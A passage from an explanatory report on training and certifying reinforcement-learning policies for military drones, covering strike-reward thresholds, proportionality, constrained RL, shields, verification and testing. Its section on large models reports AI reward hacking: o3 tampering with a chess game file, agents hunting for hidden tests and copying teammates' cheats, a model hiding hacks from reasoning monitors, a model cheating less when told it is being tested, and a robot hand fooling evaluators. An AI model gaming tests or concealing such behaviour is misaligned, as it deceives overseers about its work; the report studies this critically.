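A reward that scores the right events must also weigh them against each other. Suppose a drone has found a vehicle and must either strike or hold fire. In training, a strike earns +10 if the target is military and −50 if it is a protected object, such as an ambulance. Holding fire earns 0. If p is the probability that the target is military, given what the drone has observed, then:

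expected reward for striking = 10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50

The expected reward for a strike is above zero when p, the probability that the target is military, is greater than 5/6, or about 83%, so a well-trained policy strikes whenever its estimate of p is above that threshold. Six strikes at exactly that probability will on average destroy five military targets and one protected object, so the rewards and the penalty cancel out.

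A penalty five times the size of the reward may sound strict, but it tells the policy to accept up to a one-in-six chance of hitting an ambulance. Only the ratio matters, so rewards of +1 and −5 would have the same effect. For any gain G and penalty C, the rule is:

strike if p > C / (G + C)

| Penalty, with a gain of 10 | Policy strikes when it is surer than | Accepted risk of error at the threshold |
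|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 50 | 83.3% | 1 in 6 |
| 90 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 190 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 990 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 9,990 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

The overall error rate will be lower than the figure in the last column, because the policy's confidence will be above the threshold for many of its targets. But if the camera images rarely allow 99% confidence, a policy trained with a penalty of 990 will hardly ever fire, and developers who have to deliver a working weapon will be tempted to lower the penalty.

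The discount factor, γ, also affects the threshold. Suppose the drone could circle for seven seconds and then know for certain what the vehicle is. It would strike only if the vehicle were military, so waiting is worth 10Dp, where D is the discount over those seven seconds. Striking immediately is better only if:

p > 50 / (60 − 10D)

At ten steps a second, a γ of 0.999 makes D about 0.93, and the policy waits unless its confidence is nearly 99%. With a γ of 0.99, D is about 0.5, and the policy strikes once its confidence reaches 91%. Engineers often choose γ to make training stable, probably without realising that it also affects how carefully a weapon checks its target.

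The calculation also assumes that the policy's estimate of p is right. In the earlier example of a valley with ten army trucks and a thousand civilian vehicles, only about one alarm in six was correct. A policy trained on an even mix of vehicles would give each alarm a 95% chance of being correct and strike. Its average reward would be about −40 per strike, but nobody calculates rewards on the battlefield, so the drone would receive no signal to stop.

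A defender of learned weapons could reply that an officer approving strikes also has a threshold, which nobody can inspect, whereas a lawyer can read the "−50" and object to it. This is a fair point if someone works out the 5/6 threshold and shows it to the lawyer before training begins.

### Why proportionality has no fixed price

The strike example is about distinction. Proportionality is harder to put into a reward because the military advantage of a strike depends on the situation. Destroying a truck that is carrying blankets behind a quiet front gains little, but destroying the same truck may save many lives if it is carrying shells to a battery that is firing on a town.

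Suppose developers set a reward of 1,000 for destroying a headquarters and a fixed penalty of 50 for each civilian killed. The policy will then attack a headquarters even if up to 20 civilians would die and the enemy is about to abandon it. It will also attack when it could have waited until the civilians went home, unless the reward makes waiting worthwhile. The law requires an attacker to consider both the military advantage of destroying that headquarters at the time and whether waiting would spare civilians.

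Adding up rewards over a mission also lets the rewards for lawful targets outweigh the penalty for an unlawful attack. If an ambulance is blocking the road to six army trucks, a policy that destroys the ambulance and then the trucks loses 50 points for the ambulance and gains 60 for the trucks, for a total of +10. Under the law, an attacker may not deliberately destroy an ambulance that is doing its job, however many trucks are behind it.

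Developers could make the reward depend on the situation, but then someone would have to judge the military advantage in thousands of simulated cases. The drone would also have to recognise which case it was in, and its sensors may show only a truck when the commander knows about the battery and the town.

A better design would keep this judgement out of the reward. A recogniser would estimate p, a written rule would compare it with a threshold that the commander sets for each mission, and reinforcement learning would only fly the drone. The commander, whom the law binds, would then make the judgement. Supporters of learned swarms want them to choose what to attack as the fight changes, and this design gives up much of that. A threshold set in the morning may also be wrong by noon if people have gathered outside the bakery.

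### The head-on gun attacks

The AlphaDogfight Trials show how hard it can be to tell a badly designed score from a good tactic. Aviation Week's article *DARPA* describes how the winning program, Heron's Falco, turned hard from the start of each fight to shoot from steep angles, often nearly nose to nose. DeMay and colleagues call Falco's accurate forward gun attacks "key to Heron's success" and write that the program beat the human pilot, Banger, with quick kills as the aircraft met.

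Human pilots are not allowed to do this in training. The US Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), a manual of training rules, generally requires fighters to stay at least 500 feet (150 metres) apart. Attackers must also break off any gun attack within 9,000 feet if their aspect is more than 135 degrees. Aspect is the attacker's angle from the target's tail, so 0 degrees is directly behind the target and 180 is nose to nose. This edition appeared two years after the contest, but Aviation Week gives the same 500-foot and 135-degree limits for 2020. The contest's simulated gun reached only 3,000 feet, so every hit from an aspect above 135 degrees would have broken the gun rule.

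The simulation left out these limits, and both aircraft "were violating routinely", according to Daniel Javorsek, who ran the DARPA programme. The scoring encouraged these violations because damage per second rose as the aircraft got closer and peaked at 500 feet, the edge of the safety bubble.

The minimum altitude, or "hard deck", counted in the score. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, told Aviation Week that in earlier trials Heron's programs had dropped below it almost half the time when defending. Heron prioritized fixing this, and in the fifth duel Falco stayed above the limit even when Banger took the fight down to it. Heron's program lost no points for breaking the separation rules, however, so it had no incentive to follow them.

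Whether this was a flaw depends on the program's purpose. The rules protect pilots in training and wouldn't apply in real air combat. Banger thought following them had built habits that the AI exploited, and said he would "love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot" against a real enemy. On this view, Falco had found a tactic that training rules discourage people from using.

But the score also left out things that do matter in war. Falco never had to decide when to pull a trigger. The fight ended when the opponent's health reached zero, while a real attacker who destroys a jet 500 feet ahead may fly into the wreckage. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) quotes a speaker with the call sign Animal warning that the AI might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" of the simulation. The score was clearly wrong for a program that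 flies alongside people in peacetime, but the contest can't show whether it was wrong for war, because it didn't simulate a real gun.

DARPA's later work paid more attention to such rules. In simulated team fights in 2021, the agency assessed whether programs obeyed restrictions meant to keep them from shooting friendly aircraft. In 2023, the X-62A flew nose-to-nose attacks with people in both jets at a reported distance of 2,000 feet, well outside the 500-foot bubble. It is unclear whether the developers put the separation rule in the reward or enforced it with separate software.

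### Setting the error rate first

In the strike example, people chose the penalty and the error rate followed from it. Constrained reinforcement learning reverses this. Developers choose the error rate they will accept, and training finds the penalty. Each step has a reward and a separate cost, which might be 1 for a strike on a protected object and 0 otherwise. The goal is:

maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

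J_R is the expected total reward of a policy π, J_C is its expected total cost, and d is the bound. A bound of 0.01 would mean one wrong strike per hundred missions on average. The usual method combines the two scores in what mathematicians call the Lagrangian form:

minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of [J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)]

The multiplier λ is a penalty that adjusts itself. After each round, the training program measures the cost and updates λ with a step size η:

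new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Suppose λ starts at 50, the drone makes 0.05 wrong strikes per mission, the bound is 0.01 and η is 1,000. The new λ is 50 + 1,000 × 0.04 = 90. With a reward of 10 for a military target, the strike threshold rises from 83% to 90%. λ rises again if the drone still makes more wrong strikes than the bound allows, and falls if it makes fewer.

This is an improvement, since a lawyer can judge "one wrong strike per hundred missions" more easily than "−50". But the bound limits only an average. Over ten thousand missions it allows a hundred wrong strikes, and the policy could make all of them on one foggy day. If riskier strikes earn more reward, the policy will also tend to make wrong strikes at close to the full rate that d allows. The average also comes from the simulator and may not hold at the front.

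Senczyszyn and colleagues add that constrained methods need safety specifications in advance. Someone still has to define the cost, and "excessive" civilian harm is no easier to define as a cost than as a penalty. Their own method looks for hazards that nobody has specified. They divide a drone's mission into phases, disturb each phase with wind, sensor noise and delays, and use the failures to change the reward or the training conditions. If wind disrupts the landing, for instance, developers might train the drone in stronger wind and penalize touching down too fast. This is sensible, but the policy can still trade each new penalty against the other terms in the reward.

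### Asking people which behaviour is better

Some judgements are easier to make than to write down. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained policies from human preferences. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, and a neural network called a reward model learned to predict their choices. The reward model gives each clip a score R, and the predicted chance that people prefer clip A to clip B is:

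P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 0, the model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. An ordinary RL method then trains the policy to earn a high score from this model. With about 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, a movement that would be hard to define in a formula.

Military lawyers and officers could compare simulated strikes, and a reward model could be trained on their choices. This is the most promising way to teach a policy something about proportionality, because they can take the whole situation into account. But the reward model learns only from the cases they see, and it may blend the views of people who disagree. Like any other recogniser, it can also fail when conditions differ from those in its training data.

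The policy may also learn to produce clips that look good to the people judging them without doing the task. Instead of grasping an object, one of the team's simulated robot hands learned the easier behavior of moving between the object and the camera so that it appeared to grasp it. The equivalent for a weapon would be a strike that looks clean from the drone's own camera because the people it harmed are out of view.

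### Rules outside the policy

Developers can also put a hard rule, which engineers call a shield, between the policy and the weapon. It might block any strike within 500 metres of a mapped hospital, or any strike when p is below 99%. Its great advantage is that no amount of reward can override it, so destroying six trucks can't make up for hitting one ambulance.

Senczyszyn and colleagues consider shields effective against known hazards but weak against behaviour that nobody anticipated. A shield also depends on what the drone can detect. It can enforce a map boundary fairly reliably if navigation works and the map is up to date, but a rule against striking near civilians fails whenever the drone's recogniser misses them.

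If the shield is active during training, the policy will adapt to it too. Suppose the most valuable targets are just outside a hospital's 500-metre circle. The policy will learn to work along the edge, where a small navigation error puts a strike inside the circle. If overrides reduce the policy's reward, training also favours behaviour that avoids them. A hard rule is still the best way to enforce a limit that people can state exactly and the drone can measure, but much of the law of targeting doesn't set limits of that kind.

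### Large models still game their scores

The largest AI companies also struggle to write rewards that produce the behavior they want. They use reinforcement learning to train language models to write software and do other computer work, often rewarding them for passing automatic tests. The models can raise their scores by exploiting the tests instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

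In 2025, the research group Palisade told several models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's software in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried this in 36% of 123 runs. The instruction to win did not rule out editing the file that stored the chessboard.

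The behaviour was still common in late 2026. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave current models hard programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find them anyway, mostly on the hardest problems, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix or the computer's files for hidden tests. Gui argues that the models learned to do this in training environments where developers rewarded passing the tests and such searches had helped models pass.

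Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. These agents copied what they read without updating their parameters, so the result doesn't apply directly to drones running frozen flight policies. It is more relevant to a swarm whose members share successful tactics.

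A penalty for cheating can itself be a bad stand-in for what its designers want. In October 2026, Google described a training run that accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts in its written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented the company's safety work on the model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of cases in which the model hacked without mentioning it rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track real hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

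This was a small run, not part of any released model. But in a comparable run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the scoring, talk about hacking stayed about the same, which supports Google's explanation. A weapon's developers could make the same mistake by penalising only the wrong strikes that reviewers find in the drone's video. The policy could then avoid the penalty by aiming better or by turning the camera away before impact.

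Developers can reduce reward hacking a great deal. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary tasks, gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same tests, lists 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates vary too widely for a high rate of cheating to be an unavoidable result of reinforcement learning.

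A low cheating rate in tests may not carry over to real use, however. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. When one added line told the model that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating on that task fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

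A small flight policy can't read such a line, but it can respond to any regular difference between the test range and the front. For example, if the range never has civilians near its targets, a policy can pass every test there without learning to hold fire when civilians are present.

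## Whether a learned policy can be shown safe before use

Before commanders rely on a learned policy, they need to know how far they can trust a test or proof of its safety. Engineers assess older weapons by working out how each part can fail and combining the results. This doesn't work well for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and each of the methods researchers use instead covers only part of the problem.

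### Why engineers can't check the parts

Suppose a camera drone with handwritten software flies through a wood. It may hit a tree because its range sensor misses the trunk, because its route planner leaves too little room, or because a motor responds late. Engineers set out these causes in a diagram called a fault tree. If the sensor failure happens on one flight in 1,000, the planner failure on one in 2,000 and the motor failure on one in 5,000, the drone will hit a tree on about 1.7 flights in 1,000, and the engineers know to improve the sensor first.

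A learned policy can replace separate perception, planning and control modules with one network that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands. Senczyszyn and colleagues explain that engineers can then no longer check each module against its own requirements. Engineers could inspect the network's parameters one by one, but an individual parameter has no function of its own to check.

Aircraft certification has the same difficulty. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, notes that engineers can trace conventional source code back to the function it serves but can't do this directly with a machine-learned design.

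The problem is smaller if developers keep the recogniser and the flight policy apart, because engineers can then test the recogniser separately. But they still have to judge the flight policy as a whole.

### What clean test flights can show

The simplest approach is to fly the finished policy many times and count the failures. Let p be the chance that a flight ends in a failure, such as a strike on the wrong vehicle. If the flights are independent, the chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the largest p that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time:

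(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n test flights without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 flights without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing at the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 flights without a failure, or about 47,000 flights if there is one failure.

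At 20 minutes each, 30,000 flights take 10,000 hours, or about four months for ten drones flying eight hours a day. An army could afford this for a cheap, reusable drone, but not for a fighter. The X-62A made 21 flights in its AI tests, and even that many flights without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 13%. Strictly speaking, the count also has to start again after every change to the software.

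A simulator can run 30,000 flights quickly, but the results only show how the policy performs in simulation. Test flights also have to resemble the intended use. If fog occurs on one day in a hundred and the testers fly in all weathers, about 300 of their 30,000 flights will be in fog, which is only enough to show that the failure rate in fog is below 1%. If the test range closes in fog, they will have no evidence of how the policy performs in it.

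The flights may also be less independent than they look. If the testers make 300 flights on each of 100 days, and failures depend mainly on that day's light and weather, the flights are closer to 100 independent trials than 30,000. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3%, not 0.01%.

### Proving what a network will output

Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a chosen region, including inputs nobody has tried. A toy network shows how. It steers a drone away from an obstacle, and its only input, x, is the obstacle's position in the picture, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. Two neurons process x, and the output is their sum:

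h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

turn command = h₁ + h₂

Neural networks very commonly use the function max(0, x), called ReLU. Suppose a drone's network computes its turn command by adding the outputs of two ReLU neurons, and engineers want to prove that the command never exceeds 1.5, which would flip the drone over. Each output is between 0 and 1, and the two are never positive at the same time, so the command never exceeds 1. But a crude verifier bounds each neuron separately, so it can only establish that the sum is between 0 and 2, and the proof fails.

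The verifier can fix this by splitting the region in two. When x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is always zero, and when x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is always zero. In both halves the turn command can't exceed 1, so the proof succeeds. But each neuron that might be either zero or positive can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases.

The verifier can use less computation by replacing the fixed limits with straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is never more than (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is never more than (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these limits, x cancels out and the total is 1, so the proof succeeds without any splitting. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning program, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line limits with splitting. It passes the limits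 through the network layer by layer, adjusts the lines to tighten the limits, and splits the problem where they are still too loose.

The classic application is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its table of advice took up about two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so its designers used supervised learning to train 45 small networks to copy it. Each network had 300 neurons, took in five numbers such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and gave one of five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right". In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved, for example, that these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some proofs took hours or days of computing. The team also found a case where a network broke one of its requirements.

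Researchers have since applied verifiers to much larger networks. The 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems in the 2025 competition still included the ACAS Xu networks, but also VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The penalty reflects the harm a false proof could do, since people would stop looking for the failure it missed.

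Whether engineers can prove a network safe depends less on its size than on what they want to prove. For an image classifier, they usually try to prove that small changes to a particular picture won't change its label. This proof is useful but covers only pictures very close to one they already have. For a weapon, they would want to prove that the recogniser never labels a civilian coach as an army truck. No one can state this requirement in a form a verifier can check, because there is no mathematical description of every picture of a coach.

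A flight policy that receives a few numbers is much easier to show safe before use than one that receives camera images. The simulated quadcopter that Jamwal and Chebrolu trained takes twelve numbers as input, and engineers can state exactly which tilts and speeds are dangerous. This is a good reason to keep target recognition separate from flight control, even if a single network that turns camera images into motor commands would perform slightly better.

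### From one command to a whole flight

A proof about a single command isn't enough, because each command changes what the policy observes next. The usual extension is reachability analysis, which starts from every permitted starting state and works out every state the drone could be in one step later, then two steps later, and so on:

Sᵢ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s)) for every state s in Sᵢ }

Here Sᵢ is the set of states the drone could be in after i steps, π is the policy, and f is the physics. If no set up to Sᵢ contains a crash state, the policy is safe for i steps.

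König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, verified policies written as decision trees, which choose an action by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a speed is above some limit. Trees are easier to verify than neural networks. The verifier treats the starting states as a box, cuts the box wherever the tree's chosen action changes, moves each piece forward according to the physics, and repeats.

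One of the tasks König and colleagues used was CartPole, in which a policy moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The policy earns a point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, so the reward measures exactly what safety requires. The researchers tried to prove that each of six policies with almost perfect scores was safe for 200 steps, but they couldn't do so for any of them. For one policy, the proof stopped after 27 steps.

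The verifier slightly overestimates where the cart can go, so a failed proof may be a false alarm. But for two of the six policies, the team found actual runs that ended in failure. One of these policies failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting positions. By the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 25 million random starts for a 95% chance of seeing one such failure, but an enemy who knew the policy could try to bring about one of those 12 starting positions.

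VESPA also uses failed proofs for training. When the verifier finds a route to failure, the program goes back several steps along it and trains the policy from there. On CartPole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. At the task's usual 50 steps a second, 92.7 steps is less than two seconds of balancing. Most runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory, and the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. On an easier task, in which a car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof for all 200 steps, compared with 46 for the same procedure without this extra training.

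The proof also depends on the equations in f. König and colleagues knew them exactly because they were working with a simulator. The equations for a real drone are less certain because of gusts, worn propellers and the actions of an enemy. A verifier can allow for an opponent by assuming that it may do anything within its physical limits, but the range of possible positions grows quickly. If an enemy drone can accelerate at 10 metres per second squared in any direction, it may be up to 5 metres from its expected position after one second and 45 metres after three. A proof that the two drones never collide would have to cover every position within that range.

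*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a 2026 survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, reports that many current tools can handle only fairly shallow networks of simple types, while the best robot policies increasingly use larger and more complex designs. Manganaris and colleagues expect researchers to accept weaker guarantees in return for methods that work on realistic systems.

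### Guarantees with a probability attached

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee of this kind that doesn't require knowing the physics. The method trains a second network to predict how the drone will move, then measures how wrong its predictions are.

To set a safety margin, researchers run the policy 900 times and record the largest gap on each run between the path the second network predicts and the actual path, giving some time steps more weight than others. They sort the 900 gaps and use the 811th smallest as the margin. If the next run comes from the same source as those 900, there is at least a 90% chance that its gap will be no bigger than this margin. This method is called conformal prediction. Its guarantee holds even if the second network predicts poorly, but the margin will then be wide.

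The predicted path and its margin form a tube around the drone's likely route. The researchers calculated tubes for N = 2,000 new starting positions and counted the number, V, whose tubes never touched an unsafe state. Their theorem then gives a lower limit on the chance that a whole run is safe:

P(safe) ≥ (V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

Here α, set at 0.1, is the accepted chance that the drone leaves its tube, and δ, set at 0.05, allows for luck in the choice of starting positions. If all 2,000 tubes are safe, V/N is 1 and the square root is 0.03, so the limit is 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. At these settings, the method can't guarantee more than that, however good the policy is. A smaller α would raise the limit but also make the tubes wider, so more of them would touch something unsafe.

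The guarantee holds only if later flights resemble the ones used to set the margin. An enemy who jams a sensor or tries a new manoeuvre breaks that condition. The theorem also assumes that the 90% applies to each starting position, whereas ordinary conformal prediction ensures it only on average across all of them. The other 10% of flights could all begin in the same kind of place, such as low over water, where a commander may plan to launch every drone.

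The researchers tested their method on seven simulated control tasks. On CartPole, existing methods for safe reinforcement learning gave no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while policies trained with the new method still had a high guarantee at 50. On the drone tasks, two of the rival methods also did well, but only because their drones had learned to stay roughly in place. A safety guarantee should therefore be reported with a measure of how well the drone performs its task.

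Other probabilistic methods make similar assumptions. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026), whose funders include Singapore's defence research laboratories, calculate bounds on how often a policy breaks its safety rules. From 1,000 runs, they placed the rate between 10% and 15% on CartPole and between 9% and 18% for a simulated four-legged robot. They assume that runs during training are representative of runs in use, and call this assumption "trivial". In a war it is the main thing in doubt, though it may be reasonable for a robot in a warehouse.

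### Looking for hazards on purpose

Proving that a policy is safe, or estimating how often it is safe, requires first defining what counts as unsafe and under what conditions. Hazard analysis is a way to work this out. Senczyszyn and colleagues based their hazard analysis method, RL-STPA, on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that treats accidents as failures of control over a whole system rather than as chains of component failures. The US Army funded RL-STPA under a contract on machine learning in armaments.

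Their example is a small quadcopter that delivers a package in a forest. It has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second, and put the package down within half a metre of its target. They used PPO to train one policy for the entire mission over 20 million time steps, then divided the mission into three phases for analysis: take-off and open flight, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. Analysts can start the same policy at the beginning of a phase and examine that phase alone.

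For each phase, analysts ask how the drone's actions could be dangerous. In obstacle avoidance, it might fail to swerve, swerve when nothing is there, swerve too late, or swerve too weakly. They then disturb the simulation to see which of these failures occur. Possible disturbances include sensor noise, a camera view up to half blocked, delayed motor responses, fog, moving obstacles, and wind of up to 40 miles per hour.

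Senczyszyn and colleagues report results only for wind and for different arrangements of trees, and only for the obstacle phase, with 20 simulated runs under each condition. With a single tree in the way, the success rate fell as the wind rose:

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90% of runs. Most of the failures in both tests came from swerving with the wrong amount of force. The method revealed this pattern, which an average over a whole mission in calm weather would have hidden. Senczyszyn and colleagues then changed the training to include stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but left the results for later work.

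They are too generous, though, in concluding that the original policy is safe to use in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second, a gentle breeze. Nineteen successes in 20 runs are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, and even 20 out of 20 only rules out rates above about 14%. The drone also came within 0.25 metres of the tree in calm air. It didn't crash, but it violated one of the safety requirements the team had set at the start.

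RL-STPA is therefore better at showing where a policy is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. Senczyszyn and colleagues accept that it isn't guaranteed to find every hazard and that it depends on an accurate simulator. It also depends on the analysts' list of disturbances, which in this case doesn't include an opponent.

### A second team with its own tests

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a method for organising the whole development process, not just the search for hazards. It comes from the University of York and adapts an earlier method designed for supervised learning. Its six stages run from defining what the system must do safely, through planning, training and verification, to testing the learned component in the complete machine. Each stage produces evidence for a written argument that the system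 is safe enough, and a failure at any stage can send the developers back to an earlier one.

Under the old method, developers prepared separate datasets for training and testing. A policy trained by reinforcement learning produces its own data, so Imrie and colleagues replace the datasets with three plans: one for training, one for the developers' own tests, and one for an independent verification team. The developers don't see the third plan while they are building the system, which makes it harder for them to tune the policy to the final test, even by accident.

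The method was demonstrated on a simulated wheeled vehicle driving to a goal past an obstacle and several unsafe zones. It had to reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. The developers ran 1,000 trials, and the verification team then ran 500 with random positions and 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

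| | Requirement | Developers' trials | Random verification trials | Trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 20 at most | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | 10% at most | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both general tests but missed two of its requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the developers should revise their plans. A team that had only run more random trials would probably have approved the vehicle.

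The general tests are also weaker evidence than they appear to be. A result of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is consistent with a true rate between about 57% and 63%, so it doesn't show that the vehicle meets a 60% requirement. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the tests measured the average, and an average of 15.5 time steps could include many missions with 30 or 40.

The verification team also used data from 5,000 runs to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle, then used a program called PRISM to calculate the model's exact chances of success and collision. The results agreed closely with the random trials. However, the printed formulas swap the codes for the two outcomes, so they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions and reach the goal in no more than 10%. This is clearly a misprint, since the reported results have the outcomes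 the right way round. A real mistake like this would be serious, because a program like PRISM checks the formula it is given, even if that formula states the wrong requirement.

AMLAS-RL and RL-STPA would work well together. AMLAS-RL requires trials in dangerous situations but leaves the verification team to think of those situations, and RL-STPA gives the team a systematic way to do that.

### What civil aviation accepts

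Civil aviation has more experience than any other industry in deciding whether software is safe enough to fly. Its rules don't generally bind military aircraft, but they are a useful guide to how much specialists trust each kind of learning.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which set standards for American and European manufacturers, have worked on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation since 2019. As drafted in August 2025, the first issue covers only supervised learning with frozen models and leaves reinforcement learning to the second issue. It also excludes software above level C, on a scale that runs from A, for functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, for functions whose failure has no effect on safety.

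The first issue of the standard is running late. The 2025 presentation gave a target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft due on 31 December. By 30 June 2027, the group plans to publish a report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning. That report is only preparatory, so a finished standard for reinforcement learning is probably some years away.

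The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) went slightly further in November 2025, when it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that these cover supervised and unsupervised learning and that EASA intends to add reinforcement learning later. The specifications apply to systems that assist people or work alongside them, not to systems that operate alone.

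In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of its concept paper on AI that addresses reinforcement learning. It also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be far away or absent. The public could comment until 12 August. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September still describes the new issue as a proposal. The concept paper is guidance, not a rule, though it may shape later rules.

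| Document | Status | Kinds of learning covered |
|---|---|---|
| SAE and EUROCAE standard, first issue | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Supervised only, with frozen models |
| EASA specifications | Proposed in November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised |
| EASA concept paper, third issue | Proposed in June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning |

Neither framework yet offers an established way to certify a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Civil aviation regulators expect failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. A military developer could argue that this standard is unusually strict. An attack drone without passengers doesn't need to be that reliable, and an army at war may reasonably accept more risk. But military systems also face an enemy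 trying to make them fail, and a weapon does its worst harm when it functions correctly but hits the wrong target.

### Fewer independent testers at the Pentagon

The Pentagon has an office for independent checks of this kind, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 after complaints that the armed forces were buying weapons that didn't work as promised. The armed forces run most of the tests themselves, while the office reviews their plans for major weapons and reports on the results to the defence secretary and Congress.

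In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth said a review had found redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The cut removed about half the people whose job is to question the services' tests from outside. It did not halve the Pentagon's capacity to fly test missions, because the services kept their own test organisations.

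Learned policies make a safety reviewer's job harder. Reviewers can compare an ordinary missile's test results with decades of data on similar missiles. For a learned policy, they have to ask whether the trials were independent, whether the simulator was accurate, which conditions the developers left out, and whether anyone searched for the rare starting positions that lead to failure. Few people have the skills to do this, and AI companies also want to hire them.

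The cuts also came before the June 2026 order to rewrite the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. If more weapons use learned policies and fewer outsiders review them, officials will rely more on developers' own trials. In the York example, such trials missed problems that a separate team found. Faster computers can run many more trials, but someone still has to choose which conditions to test.

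## How to check a system that learned without labels

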